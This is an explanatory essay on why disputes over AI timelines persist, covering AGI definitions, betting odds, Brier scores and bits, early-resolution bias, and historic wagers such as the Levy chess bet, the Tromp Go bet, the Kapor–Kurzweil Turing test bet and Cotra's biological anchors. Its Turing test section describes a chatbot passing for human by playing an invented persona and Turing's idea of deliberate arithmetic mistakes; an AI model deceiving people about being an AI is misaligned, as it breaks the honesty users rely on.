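# Why Disputes over AI Timelines Persist, and What Public Bets Have Settled

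## What a wager on AI can and cannot measure

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Forecasters usually give a probability spread over years, for example a 10% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2045, though in conversation people tend to reduce this to a single date. Researchers have published such dates since the 1950s, and a smaller number of people have bet money that someone else's date was wrong. These bets make a useful record because the parties agree on the claim, the deadline and the odds beforehand. How much anyone can infer from that record depends on the odds, the scoring, and exactly what the parties bet on.

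### Timelines and their targets

The most familiar target is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work a human can. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions of AGI and related concepts. OpenAI's charter refers to most economically valuable work. Other definitions require AI to match the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task, or to automate AI research itself. The choice of definition can move a date by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but an even chance of fully automating human labour only by 2116.

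In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to make AGI measurable by taking a well-educated adult as the standard and adapting psychological tests across ten areas such as memory and reasoning. On their scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. They add that the single total could mislead, and that by AGI they mean human-level AI, which is different from economically valuable AI.

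The lack of an agreed test became obvious in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought "we're there", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip-maker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man had named a definition or a threshold, and that no generally accepted empirical test exists. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, an article published the same month, noted that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions but has not yet arrived by others. According to *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site Huxiu, a fixed period has replaced an AGI clause in OpenAI's contract terms.

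More evidence about what AI systems can do may not do much to settle disputes over timelines. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes the 2023 argument over a paper that reported "sparks" of general intelligence in an early frontier model. The two sides largely agreed on what the model had done but disagreed on whether it counted as general intelligence.

"Transformative AI" avoids this difficulty by describing effects. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, used the term for AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, complains that most readers imagine something much smaller, though on the historical measures he charted, the industrial revolution outweighed the Black Death and both world wars. The scale is clear enough, but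 *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) finds it far from obvious what it would mean in practice for advances in AI to cause a change of that size. A wager on effects may also settle long after AI has the ability to produce them. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector lagged by two to four decades. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

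Apart from arguing over words, forecasters have a deeper disagreement about what will lead to AGI. One view is that capability follows from growth in compute, the amount of calculation used to train and run a system. Its supporters point to scaling laws, the measured regularities by which models improve as compute and data grow. These have held over several orders of magnitude, and some forecasters have built timeline models on compute. The opposing view is that AGI requires new ideas, because present systems lack things that more compute will not supply, such as causal reasoning or an internal model of the world. Sarma and colleagues associate the compute view with dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s, and the new-ideas view with anything from the mid-2030s to the 2050s or later. A wager between the two camps is hard to design because both expect benchmark scores to keep rising. A bet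 on a score separates them only if they give that score clearly different probabilities.

### Odds and beliefs

Suppose someone stakes *s* to win *w* on an event and believes it has probability *p*. The average gain is *pw* − (1 − *p*)*s*, which is zero when *p* = *s*/(*s* + *w*). This break-even probability is the implied probability of the odds. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (Aldous and Bruss, 2023) gives the example of a $7 bet on a horse at 4 to 1 against. The bet would win $28, so the implied probability is 7/35, or 20%.

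The probability implied by a bet's odds need not be either party's estimate. If one person thinks an event has a 20% chance and a friend thinks 30%, odds implying any probability between the two look favourable to both, and they might settle on 25%. An outsider learns only that one party's estimate is above 25% and the other's is below. Someone who believed the chance was 95% would have taken the same side as the friend.

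Social habit also weakens the link between the odds people accept and what they believe. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2007), described people who say they are sure of a result, refuse to bet at 100 to 1, and then offer even money. He prefers the explanation that the prospect of losing money makes people notice how little they know, but he allows that they may be bargaining or may think only even bets are fair. One or both parties to an even bet therefore often have a strong opinion that the odds don't reflect.

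The length of a bet also matters, since many AI bets run for years. If each party puts $100 into an account that pays no interest for ten years, when they could have earned 5% a year elsewhere, each gives up about $163 for a chance at $200. Neither should accept unless they think their own side is at least 81% likely to win, so an even bet on those terms makes sense only between people whose estimates are very far apart.

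Prediction markets, where many people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, reduce these problems but don't remove them. Manski (2006), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, showed that under simple assumptions the market price only gives a range that contains the traders' average belief. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that in a broad class of models the price is usually close to that average. This result does not extend to the price in a two-person bet, which has no crowd to average over.

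Betting rewards accuracy in the long run. Aldous and Bruss consider two people, A and B, whose probability estimates have unbiased errors. They bet at a price halfway between their estimates, and they bet more the further apart those estimates are. A then gains an average of κ(σ<sub>B</sub>² − σ<sub>A</sub>²)/4 per bet, where σ is the typical size of each person's error and κ sets the scale of the stakes. Suppose A is typically wrong by 10 percentage points and B by 20, and each buys or sells 100 one-dollar contracts for every 10 points between their own estimate and the price. Then κ is 1,000 and A gains $7.50 per bet on average, but A typically wins or loses more than $50 on a single bet near even odds.

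### Scoring forecasts

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 20% to each of 50 events, about ten of them should occur. Calibration is a property of a collection of forecasts, so a forecaster who gave 20% to an event that then occurred may still be perfectly calibrated.

A forecaster can also be well calibrated while knowing very little. If 20 of 100 questions come out "yes", a forecaster who answers 20% every time is calibrated but gives no indication of which events to expect. Suppose a colleague gives 60% to 30 of the questions, 18 of which come out "yes", and 3% to the other 70, two of which come out "yes". The colleague is about as well calibrated and far more useful.

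The Brier score reflects this difference. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed it for weather forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). In its usual modern form, it is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Averaged over the 100 questions, the forecaster who always answers 20% scores 0.16 and the colleague scores about 0.09.

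Brier scores from different sets of questions are not comparable. A forecaster who knows that a coin is fair scores 0.25 per toss, while one who answers 5% to every question gets a better score, under 0.05, if 5% of the events occur. The Brier score also changes little when a forecaster is wrong about rare events. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), it puts too much weight on questions about common events, those with a high base rate. A forecast of 80% when the true chance is 40% adds 0.16 to the expected score, but a forecast of 10% when the true chance is 5% adds only 0.0025, though both forecasts are twice the true chance. This is a weakness because many disputes about AI concern events to which one side gives a few per cent.

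Bits of credit suit such cases better. The number of bits a forecaster earns over another is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they gave to what happened. In the 2022 post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave an 8% chance, and Eliezer Yudkowsky 16%, to an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky would earn log₂(16/8), or one bit, if it happened, and Christiano would earn log₂(92/84), about an eighth of a bit, if it did not. Bits add up over independent questions, and a ten-bit lead means that one forecaster gave the actual outcomes about a thousand times the probability the other did.

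One settled bet reveals very little about calibration and not much about relative skill. According to *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), if two forecasters typically differ by δ, luck gives the difference between their average Brier scores a standard deviation of up to δ/√N after N questions. Suppose one forecaster's probabilities are all exactly right and the other's are all off by 20 points. The better forecaster's expected advantage is 0.2², or 0.04, per question. After one question, the standard deviation can be as large as 0.2, five times the advantage. At this upper limit, the standard deviation equals the advantage after 25 questions and is half the advantage after 100.

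The same arithmetic applies when bets are scored in bits. If 16% were the correct probability in the Olympiad case, Yudkowsky's expected gain from the question would have been about 0.05 bits, so it would take about twenty such questions to yield one bit on average. Christiano also objected to reading much into the result because both men had put only a few hours into the question and had been unable to find a clean disagreement to bet on about the deeper matters that divided them.

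### Bets that settle early

Almost any tally of AI wagers is also distorted because a bet that AI will not do something by a given date can be lost early but cannot be won until that date.

Suppose a sceptic makes 100 five-year bets, each that AI will not reach a particular achievement in time. The achievements are unrelated, and each bet is fair at 50%. If an achievement not yet reached has the same chance of arriving each month, the chance that it is still missing after *t* years is 0.5 raised to the power *t*/5, which gives the following expected record.

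| Years elapsed | Lost by sceptics | Won by sceptics | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 0 | 87 |
| 2 | 24 | 0 | 76 |
| 3 | 34 | 0 | 66 |
| 4 | 43 | 0 | 57 |
| 5 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

After two years, a list of the settled bets would show 24 defeats for the sceptics and no victories, even though the odds were fair. If the true chance of each achievement were 20%, so that the odds favoured the sceptics, the list would show about nine defeats and still no victories. At 80%, it would show about 47 defeats and no victories. Estimating the true chance requires knowing how many of the original 100 bets have settled, which an observer who never recorded the open bets cannot work out.

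Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each. At any moment before the last deadline, this forecaster's probabilities looked too low when judged on the events with known outcomes. He then examined 2,018 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and found that including the 35 whose deadlines had not yet passed raised the apparent frequency of events, relative to the forecasts, by 1.47 percentage points.

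His remedy is to count only the forecasts whose scheduled deadline has passed, whether or not they resolved early. This delays the assessment, since a tally made in 2026 would have to leave out every bet that runs to 2030, including those already paid. Lehmann's better solution is to collect a probability for each year from the start, which a full timeline provides. An observer can then compare 24 settled bets at the end of year two with the number the forecaster expected by then.

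### Resolution criteria

All of this assumes that both parties can tell who has won, which is decided by written rules called resolution criteria. Because "AGI" has no agreed test, the rules have to replace it with something checkable and usually narrower. Sarma and colleagues argue that narrower targets are easier to reach, so dates from prediction platforms probably run earlier than those from surveys that ask about the broad idea.

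A small clause in a bet's terms can decide who wins a large sum. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI can work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and, according to AGI Society, 99.9% through an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. Either side could have won a bet on whether the model would pass 90%, depending on which set-up, if any, the terms specified.

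People can lose a bet on its wording while being right about the substance. Yudkowsky noticed that the official Olympiad challenge required developers to publish their system before the contest, so a capable but secret AI would not count, and he restated his forecast in terms of technical ability. Wording can also make a bet too easy to win. Christiano had made a separate prediction about the "hardest" Olympiad problem, which he identified by its position on the paper and its subject. A reader replied that problem 3 of the 2005 contest, though difficult for people, could be solved by a routine algebraic method. An AI might then meet the terms of the bet without the ingenuity the bet was meant to detect.

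More detailed rules do not fully solve this problem. *Systematizing Epistemics* compares it with accounting, where explicit rules need frequent updating and general principles leave boundaries vague. Bettors can similarly write exact rules and accept an occasional absurd result, or appoint a judge they both trust to follow the spirit of the bet.

A benchmark score can be genuine and still fail to show the ability it is meant to measure. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and by 2023 GPT-4 scored 86.4% on it, close to human experts. Researchers later hid one of the answer options and asked the model to supply it. The model did so correctly 57% of the time, which raised the suspicion that it had seen the questions in training. Someone who had bet on a score above 80% by that year would have deserved to win, but the loser could still reasonably have doubted that the model understood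 the subjects.

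## 1957 to 2011: early predictions and the chess, Go and Turing test wagers

One of the earliest AI forecasts with a deadline came from Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, and Allen Newell, his partner in writing some of the first AI programs. Simon presented it in a talk to the Operations Research Society of America on 14 November 1957, which was published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). They predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition", and that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued. They also predicted that by then most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about programs. They attached no probabilities or stakes to these predictions.

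Simon conceded that there were still very few successful examples. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the passage, which mentions a program that proved theorems, one that played a fair game of checkers and several that could play rudimentary chess.

None of the four predictions had clearly come true by 1967. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, forty years after the talk, but *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* (Sullivan, 1997) pointed out that the official title had not been at stake. Sullivan's best candidate for the theorem was the Robbins problem in algebra, which mathematicians had failed to solve for 60 years before reasoning software at Argonne National Laboratory solved it in 1996. A person had posed the problem, however, so the computer had proved the theorem but not discovered it.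 Sullivan could think of nothing that fulfilled the prediction about music, and he found the one about psychology hard to assess.

Simon defended his predictions in a 1998 email exchange with Rapaport, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, calling them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and saying he would make them again for the same reasons. According to *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*, he also acknowledged that his ten-year estimate for chess was off by a factor of four.

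### The Levy bet

In August 1968 David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, went to a party during an AI workshop in Edinburgh and beat John McCarthy in a game. McCarthy, the Stanford professor who had given artificial intelligence its name, replied that a program would beat Levy within ten years. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), Levy recalled thinking this was nonsense and proposing a bet of £500, more than half his annual salary of £895. McCarthy called over to their host, Donald Michie, who ran the university's machine intelligence department, and Michie asked to take half of McCarthy's side. They shook hands and wrote nothing down. Levy would win if no program had defeated him by the end of August 1978.

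Two more researchers joined later, and Michie doubled his share.

| Opponent | Joined | Stake | Paid in 1978? |
|---|---|---|---|
| John McCarthy | 1968 | £250 | Yes |
| Donald Michie | 1968 | £250, raised to £500 around 1974 | Yes |
| Seymour Papert, MIT | about 1969 | £250 | Yes |
| Ed Kozdrowicki, chess programmer | about 1971 | £250 | No |

The total of £1,250 is easy to confuse with the dollar value of the original £500, which *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982) puts at $1,250. ChessBase's *Computer chess history* also exaggerates the claim by saying the researchers predicted the defeat of the world champion, a much bolder forecast than the defeat of Levy.

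All the bets were at even money, so each opponent presumably thought a program had at least a 50% chance. Papert was more confident. He offered to bet on five years, but Levy thought that would be unfair to Papert and talked him into ten. Michie raised his stake with only about four years left, and made a side bet that the winning program would be one he had helped to develop. The four opponents were well informed, but they all bet on the same question, so their losses count as one result.

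Levy played the deciding match in Toronto against Chess 4.7, a program by David Slate and Larry Atkin that ran on a powerful Control Data computer in Minneapolis. The match began on 26 August 1978 and ran into September, slightly past the deadline. Levy planned to make slow moves whose purpose lay further ahead than the program could look. He nearly lost the first game but drew it, then won the next two. In the fourth he chose a sharp, unsound opening to see what would happen and lost, saying later that the program "just killed me". Levy won the match 3½–1½, according to Chessprogramming wiki's *Levy versus Chess 1978*.

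Kozdrowicki did not respond to Levy's calls and letters about the money, according to a letter by Levy reproduced in Chessprogramming wiki's *David Levy*. Levy had therefore risked £1,250 to collect £1,000. A bettor who foresaw this would need to be 56% sure of winning to break even, rather than the 50% implied by the nominal odds.

McCarthy wrote in a letter with his cheque that he did not mind losing. He had expected an intelligent program to beat Levy, he explained, but the real progress had come from "brute force" programs that examined enormous numbers of positions. If Chess 4.7 had won, McCarthy would have won the bet even though he thought the reasoning behind his forecast had failed.

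Levy then won a five-year, $1,000 bet with the computer scientist Dan McCracken by beating the program Cray Blitz in 1984. He could see the programs improving, so he stopped betting and offered a prize instead, with $1,000 of his own and $4,000 from *Omni* magazine going to the first team whose program beat him in a match. Deep Thought, from Carnegie Mellon University, won the prize in London in December 1989, beating him by four games to none. Levy had predicted that score. Chessprogramming wiki's *Levy versus Deep Thought 1989* quotes Peter Jansen, one of the program's developers, as recalling that the bookmakers' odds before the match strongly favoured the human. Levy had not competed seriously for more than ten years, but he judged the programs well both when he expected to win and when he expected to lose.

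According to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, a panel at a 1984 computing conference could not agree on whether a computer would ever beat the best human chess player. Deep Blue did so in 1997.

### The bet on Go

In 1997 Darren Cook surveyed Go programmers and others on when a program would reach 1-dan (*shodan*), the lowest amateur master grade. According to computer-go.info, John Tromp, a Dutch player ranked 1-kyu, one grade below 1-dan, replied that he wondered whether people would be so optimistic with $1,000 at stake. He offered to bet that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011, and Cook accepted.

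They agreed to settle the bet in London in the last four days of December 2010. In a poll on the forum thread *The Shodan Go Bet* (2010), 22 of 36 voters expected Tromp to win and seven expected the computer to win. Tromp won. The American Go E-Journal announced a rematch for January 2012 against Zen, one of the strongest programs, and Zen won it 3–1. Commenters in *Rerun of the Tromp-Taylor bet* (2012) were impressed, though one suggested that Tromp might have been tired, because he played at eight in the evening and the last game was on a Monday.

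If the deadline had been 13 months later, Cook would probably have won. Tromp had also improved. Forum members described him as a 2-dan in 2010 and a 3-dan in 2012, so a program could have reached the 1-dan standard of Cook's survey and still lost to him. A bet against a named player depends on how that player's skill changes. Levy had been getting rustier, which eventually favoured the machines.

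### What moved each game

Chess programs of the period looked ahead through moves and replies, then scored the resulting positions with a formula that counted material and other features. A typical position has about 35 legal moves. Even with the standard method of skipping lines that cannot affect the result, searching one half-move deeper takes at best about six times (√35) as much work. Faster hardware therefore increases search depth by a predictable amount. Deep Thought, which had purpose-built chips, examined about a million positions a second, according to The Spectator (1989). Deep Blue examined about 200 million, enough for roughly three more half-moves by this estimate.

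The method worked badly in Go. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, so each half-move multiplies the work by about 16, and the same 200-fold gain in speed would extend the search by less than two half-moves. A bigger problem was that nobody knew how to write a quick formula for judging who was ahead.

Monte Carlo tree search, which the French computer scientist Rémi Coulom introduced in 2006, does not need such a formula. The program keeps a tree of the positions it has considered, with a record of wins for each move. It follows moves down the tree, adds a new position at the end, and finishes the game from there with largely random moves. It then updates the record of every move on the path and starts again. In a widely used version, the program picks at each step the move with the highest value of *w*/*n* + *c*√(ln *N*/*n*), where *w* is the number of wins in *n* tries of that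 move, *N* is the total number of tries from that position, and *c* is a constant. The first term favours moves that have won often, and the second favours moves the program has rarely tried. After thousands of such games, the most-tried move is usually a good one.

Progress in both chess and Go came from new ideas as well as more compute. Levy, who directed many of the early computer chess tournaments, thought the main reason programs grew stronger each year was that their programmers met there and swapped ideas. Before the 1989 match, Deep Thought's team had added 30 new terms to its scoring formula. In Go, the physicist Bernd Brügmann had tried random games in 1993, without the search tree and on much slower computers, and his program played like a beginner. The 2006 method was a real invention, but it also let Go programmers turn more compute into better play.

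Levy's side bets on the ending of rook and pawn against rook show how abruptly a new method can change the odds. In 1974 he bet the programmers of a chess program called CHAOS $100 that they could not make a computer play it perfectly within a year. They were unable even to start, and they paid him. In 1977 he made a similar bet with Vladimir Arlazarov, of the Soviet program Kaissa, for a case of Scotch against a case of vodka. He lost about a year later, after Arlazarov's team used a computer to work out the ending exhaustively. Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs who had heard Levy's challenge in the mid-1970s, had the same idea of a table that held the answer to every position. Levy told him the ending would take too many moves of look-ahead, which was a sound objection to a program that searches for moves but did not apply to a table.

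Forecasts based on compute are generally limited because it can be hard to predict how programmers will use the hardware, even when the hardware trend itself is quite predictable.

### Counting the brain's operations

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, probably made the first detailed AI timelines based on computing power. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he estimated that the human brain performs about 10 trillion operations a second, and he expected a supercomputer to match it by 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to do so by 2030.

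Ten years later, his article *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* explained the method. The retina processes about ten images a second, each of about a million points. From his work in robot vision, Moravec estimated that a computer would need about a billion instructions a second to do the same. The brain is roughly 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he put its equivalent at 100 trillion instructions a second. A good personal computer of the late 1990s would have to double in speed about 17 times to reach that figure. At 18 months per doubling, this would take about 25 years, so Moravec expected cheap machines with enough power in the 2020s.

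In 2017 a $699 graphics card passed 10 trillion operations a second, the speed Moravec estimated in 1988 would match the human brain. He had expected personal computers to reach it in 2030. The card did not let a computer think like a person, because Moravec had estimated only the hardware required, not the software. Later forecasters tried to fill this gap, notably with the 2020 biological anchors model, which estimated the compute needed to train a system as well as to run it.

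Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, two researchers on the future of AI, called this type of argument "Moore's law hence AI". *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) distinguishes "grind", steady work that people can schedule fairly well, from insight, which they can't. A forecast from hardware treats AI as grind, so it holds only if the forecaster has also shown that no new insight is necessary. Armstrong and Sotala found that this step was often missing. Their example of an insight that nobody could schedule was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers that was still unproved when they wrote.

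### Kapor against Kurzweil

The inventor Ray Kurzweil extended the hardware argument to software. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he reasoned that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year, that models of the brain would follow, and that by the end of the 2020s engineers would have the hardware and software to emulate human intelligence. He predicted that a computer would then pass the Turing test, in which a judge chats by text with a machine and with people and tries to tell which is which.

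Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, disagreed, and in 2002 he and Kurzweil made the first wager on Long Bets, a site run by the Long Now Foundation. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) has a stake of $20,000, which goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. Kapor argued that a judge may ask about anything in human experience, and that people draw on having a body, feelings and a life among others, which a machine could not learn about from text. Kurzweil replied that a machine with a human-level brain design could learn these things the way people do.

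Under the rules, published as *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), a committee of three, with one member for each side and a neutral one, picks three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges do not know. Each judge interviews the computer and the foils for two hours apiece, 24 hours in all. Kurzweil wins if a computer meets two conditions before the end of 2029. At least two of the judges must take it for a human, and when they rank the four candidates from least to most human, its median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the foils.

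Even these rules do not specify how many trials the computer must pass in a session of at least three. Suppose a machine has an even chance of fooling each judge independently. It then has a 50% chance of meeting the first condition in any one trial, an 87.5% chance of meeting it at least once in three trials, and a 12.5% chance of meeting it in all three. The committee would have to choose between these standards, presumably when it already had a particular machine to judge.

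In June 2014, well before the deadline, the University of Reading announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the Turing test. Kurzweil did not accept that he had won (Integral Options, 2014), and he expected a long period of dubious claims (*How hard should the Turing test be?*, 2014). Much stronger evidence came in 2025, when Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, published *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Their judges talked to a person and a machine side by side. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to play a particular kind of young person, the judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. The bet's protocol is harder in several ways.

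| | Reading, 2014 | San Diego, 2025 | Kapor and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 2 hours |
| Judges | Invited panel of 30 | Students and online workers | Three people chosen by the committee |
| Standard | Fool 30% of judges | Pass for the human at least as often as the real person | Fool two of three judges and rank level with two of three people |

A judge with two hours can return to an earlier answer, set long tasks or probe for inconsistencies, so passing a five-minute test is only weak evidence that a model would pass under the bet's rules. The five-minute result does count against Kapor's argument, because these models learned mainly from text. It also counts somewhat against Kurzweil's, because nobody built them by copying the brain.

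Another objection is that the rules reward deception. The computer and the foils may invent life histories, and a machine that answered honestly when a judge asked whether it was human would almost certainly fail. Alan Turing suggested in 1950 that a machine would have to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic to avoid giving itself away. Companies generally train their chatbots to admit to being AI, and in the San Diego study, GPT-4.5 passed for the human only 36% of the time when it wasn't told to play a character. Kapor could therefore win even if the ability existed, because nobody wanted to build a convincing liar or pay for the test. Kurzweil's supporters can answer that the foils may lie too, and that a system that can keep up a false life story under two hours of questioning must understand people rather well.

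The wager has three years left to run, and the Long Now Foundation has announced no winner. Under the rules of Manifold's prediction market *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, only a test arranged by the foundation counts. Kurzweil can ask for one early if he raises the money, while Kapor has to wait until the end of 2029. In September 2025 forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave Kurzweil an 85% chance. On a separate Metaculus question about a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test, the median date was April 2029, which implies a little over a 50% chance by the same deadline. The forecasters apparently thought the bet's test would be easier to pass than the one in the second question.

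### A database of dated predictions

Simon, Moravec and Kurzweil are famous cases, which makes them a poor sample. Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 predictions about AI since 1950, which two researchers had compiled by searching the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, meaning a machine with cognitive abilities comparable to a person's. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, for example by taking the midpoint of a range.

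Gaps of fifty years between experts' predicted dates were common. The most common prediction was that human-level AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years, which accounted for 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%). Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. They had expected little difference, because people tend to develop good judgement when they get quick feedback, and forecasters of human-level AI get none. The predictions gave little support to a popular theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive at the end of their own lifetimes, as only 12 of 55 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

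The comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016) noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the public spreadsheet had no column for expertise. The 62 "experts" were the entries marked "expert authority", which meant that the prediction rested on expert intuition without further argument. Kurzweil and Moravec each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error, and Armstrong regrouped the data by occupation. Among researchers working specifically on AGI, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers. The samples are small, but the groups do seem to differ.

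AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* went further, removing duplicates, survey summaries and entries that were not about general AI, and adding some that the compilers had missed. This left 65 predictions. Among those made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. AGI researchers could know more, or people who expect AGI soon could be more likely to work on it. Public statements also gave dates about a decade earlier than surveys of similar people, probably because people with striking predictions are more eager to announce them.

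Open Philanthropy (2016) found evidence of widespread over-optimism in the field's first years, and the six earliest predictions in the AI Impacts data all expected AI in less than 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. But when Michie surveyed computer scientists in the early 1970s, most expected human-level AI to take more than 40 years. The original database had counted that survey as one prediction.

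Armstrong and Sotala also compared current predictions with 15 that had already failed, and found that the two sets looked alike. But in 2012 every prediction of human-level AI with a known outcome was a failure, because nobody had built such a machine and only the early dates had passed. The most popular prediction, 16 to 25 years, gave a date between 2026 and 2035 if made in 2010. The reverse happens with bets that AI will not reach some milestone, where the early results are all defeats for sceptics.

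## 2020 to 2022: forecasts from computing power and the objection from missing ideas

In September 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, posted *Draft report on AI timelines*, which readers called the biological anchors report. Moravec had estimated the hardware that could run a mind, but Cotra estimated the compute needed to train one, because developers now use vastly more compute to train an AI system than to get one answer from it. She asked readers not to post the main charts on social media because many of her inputs were still changing and the conclusions did not represent Open Philanthropy's view.

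She tried to forecast when a developer could first afford to train a single model that, running in many copies, would be transformative AI in Open Philanthropy's sense. In the AXRP podcast episode *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she defined it more measurably as AI that makes the world economy grow ten times as fast.

### The anchors

Cotra first estimated how much compute the training would take with 2020 methods, and then when someone would be able to afford it. Nobody had trained such a model, so for the first estimate she treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence was possible and asked how much compute had gone into producing a brain. She measured compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a 2022 guide to the report, lists her six answers and the weight she gave to each.

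| Anchor | What the training run has to match | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A network with one parameter per byte of the human genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
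| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The evolution figure is based on the assumption that about 10²¹ creatures were alive at any time, each computing about as much as a nematode worm. Cotra raised the lifetime figure from 10²⁷, partly because engineers rarely match nature's efficiency and partly because 10²⁷ implied that systems not far beyond those of 2020 were quite likely to be transformative already, which they clearly weren't.

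For the horizon anchors, Cotra multiplied the compute a model uses per "subjective second" by the number of subjective seconds in its training data. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process the data a person takes in during one second, which for text is three or four words. Models need more training data if they are larger or have to wait longer for feedback, a wait Cotra called the effective horizon length. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback immediately, while one learning to run a company might wait months. Each step up in the table lengthens the horizon a thousandfold and raises the compute about 300-fold. Cotra named the horizon length as her largest source of uncertainty.

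She kept the last 10% of the weight for the possibility that every anchor was far too low, but set aside no matching share in case they were all too high.

### From compute to a date

GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, eleven orders of magnitude (factors of ten) less than the medium-horizon anchor. Cotra expected three trends to close the gap. The price of computation would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen by six orders of magnitude. Spending on the largest training runs would rise sharply until 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. Better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years, up to a limit that depended on the anchor.

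Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Under Cotra's assumptions, it grows about 2.5-fold a year after 2025.

The forecast date then comes mostly from dividing the gap between available and required compute by the growth rate. Suppose the gap is ten orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows by half an order a year (a factor of 3.2), closing the gap takes 20 years. If it grows by a full order a year, closing the gap takes 10. Saving those ten years at the slower rate would mean cutting the requirement 100,000-fold. A tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by only two years at the slower rate and one year at the faster. The date therefore depends heavily on the growth rate and less on the exact size of the brain comparison. Very large errors still matter, because the lifetime and evolution anchors are 13 orders apart, which is 26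 years at half an order a year.

Cotra's model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052, which she rounded to 2050, and about 78% by 2100. The odder anchors had little effect on the median because they nearly cancel out. The weighted average of the exponents in the table is 34.8, compared with 34.5 for the medium horizon alone. At half an order of magnitude a year, that difference amounts to about eight months.

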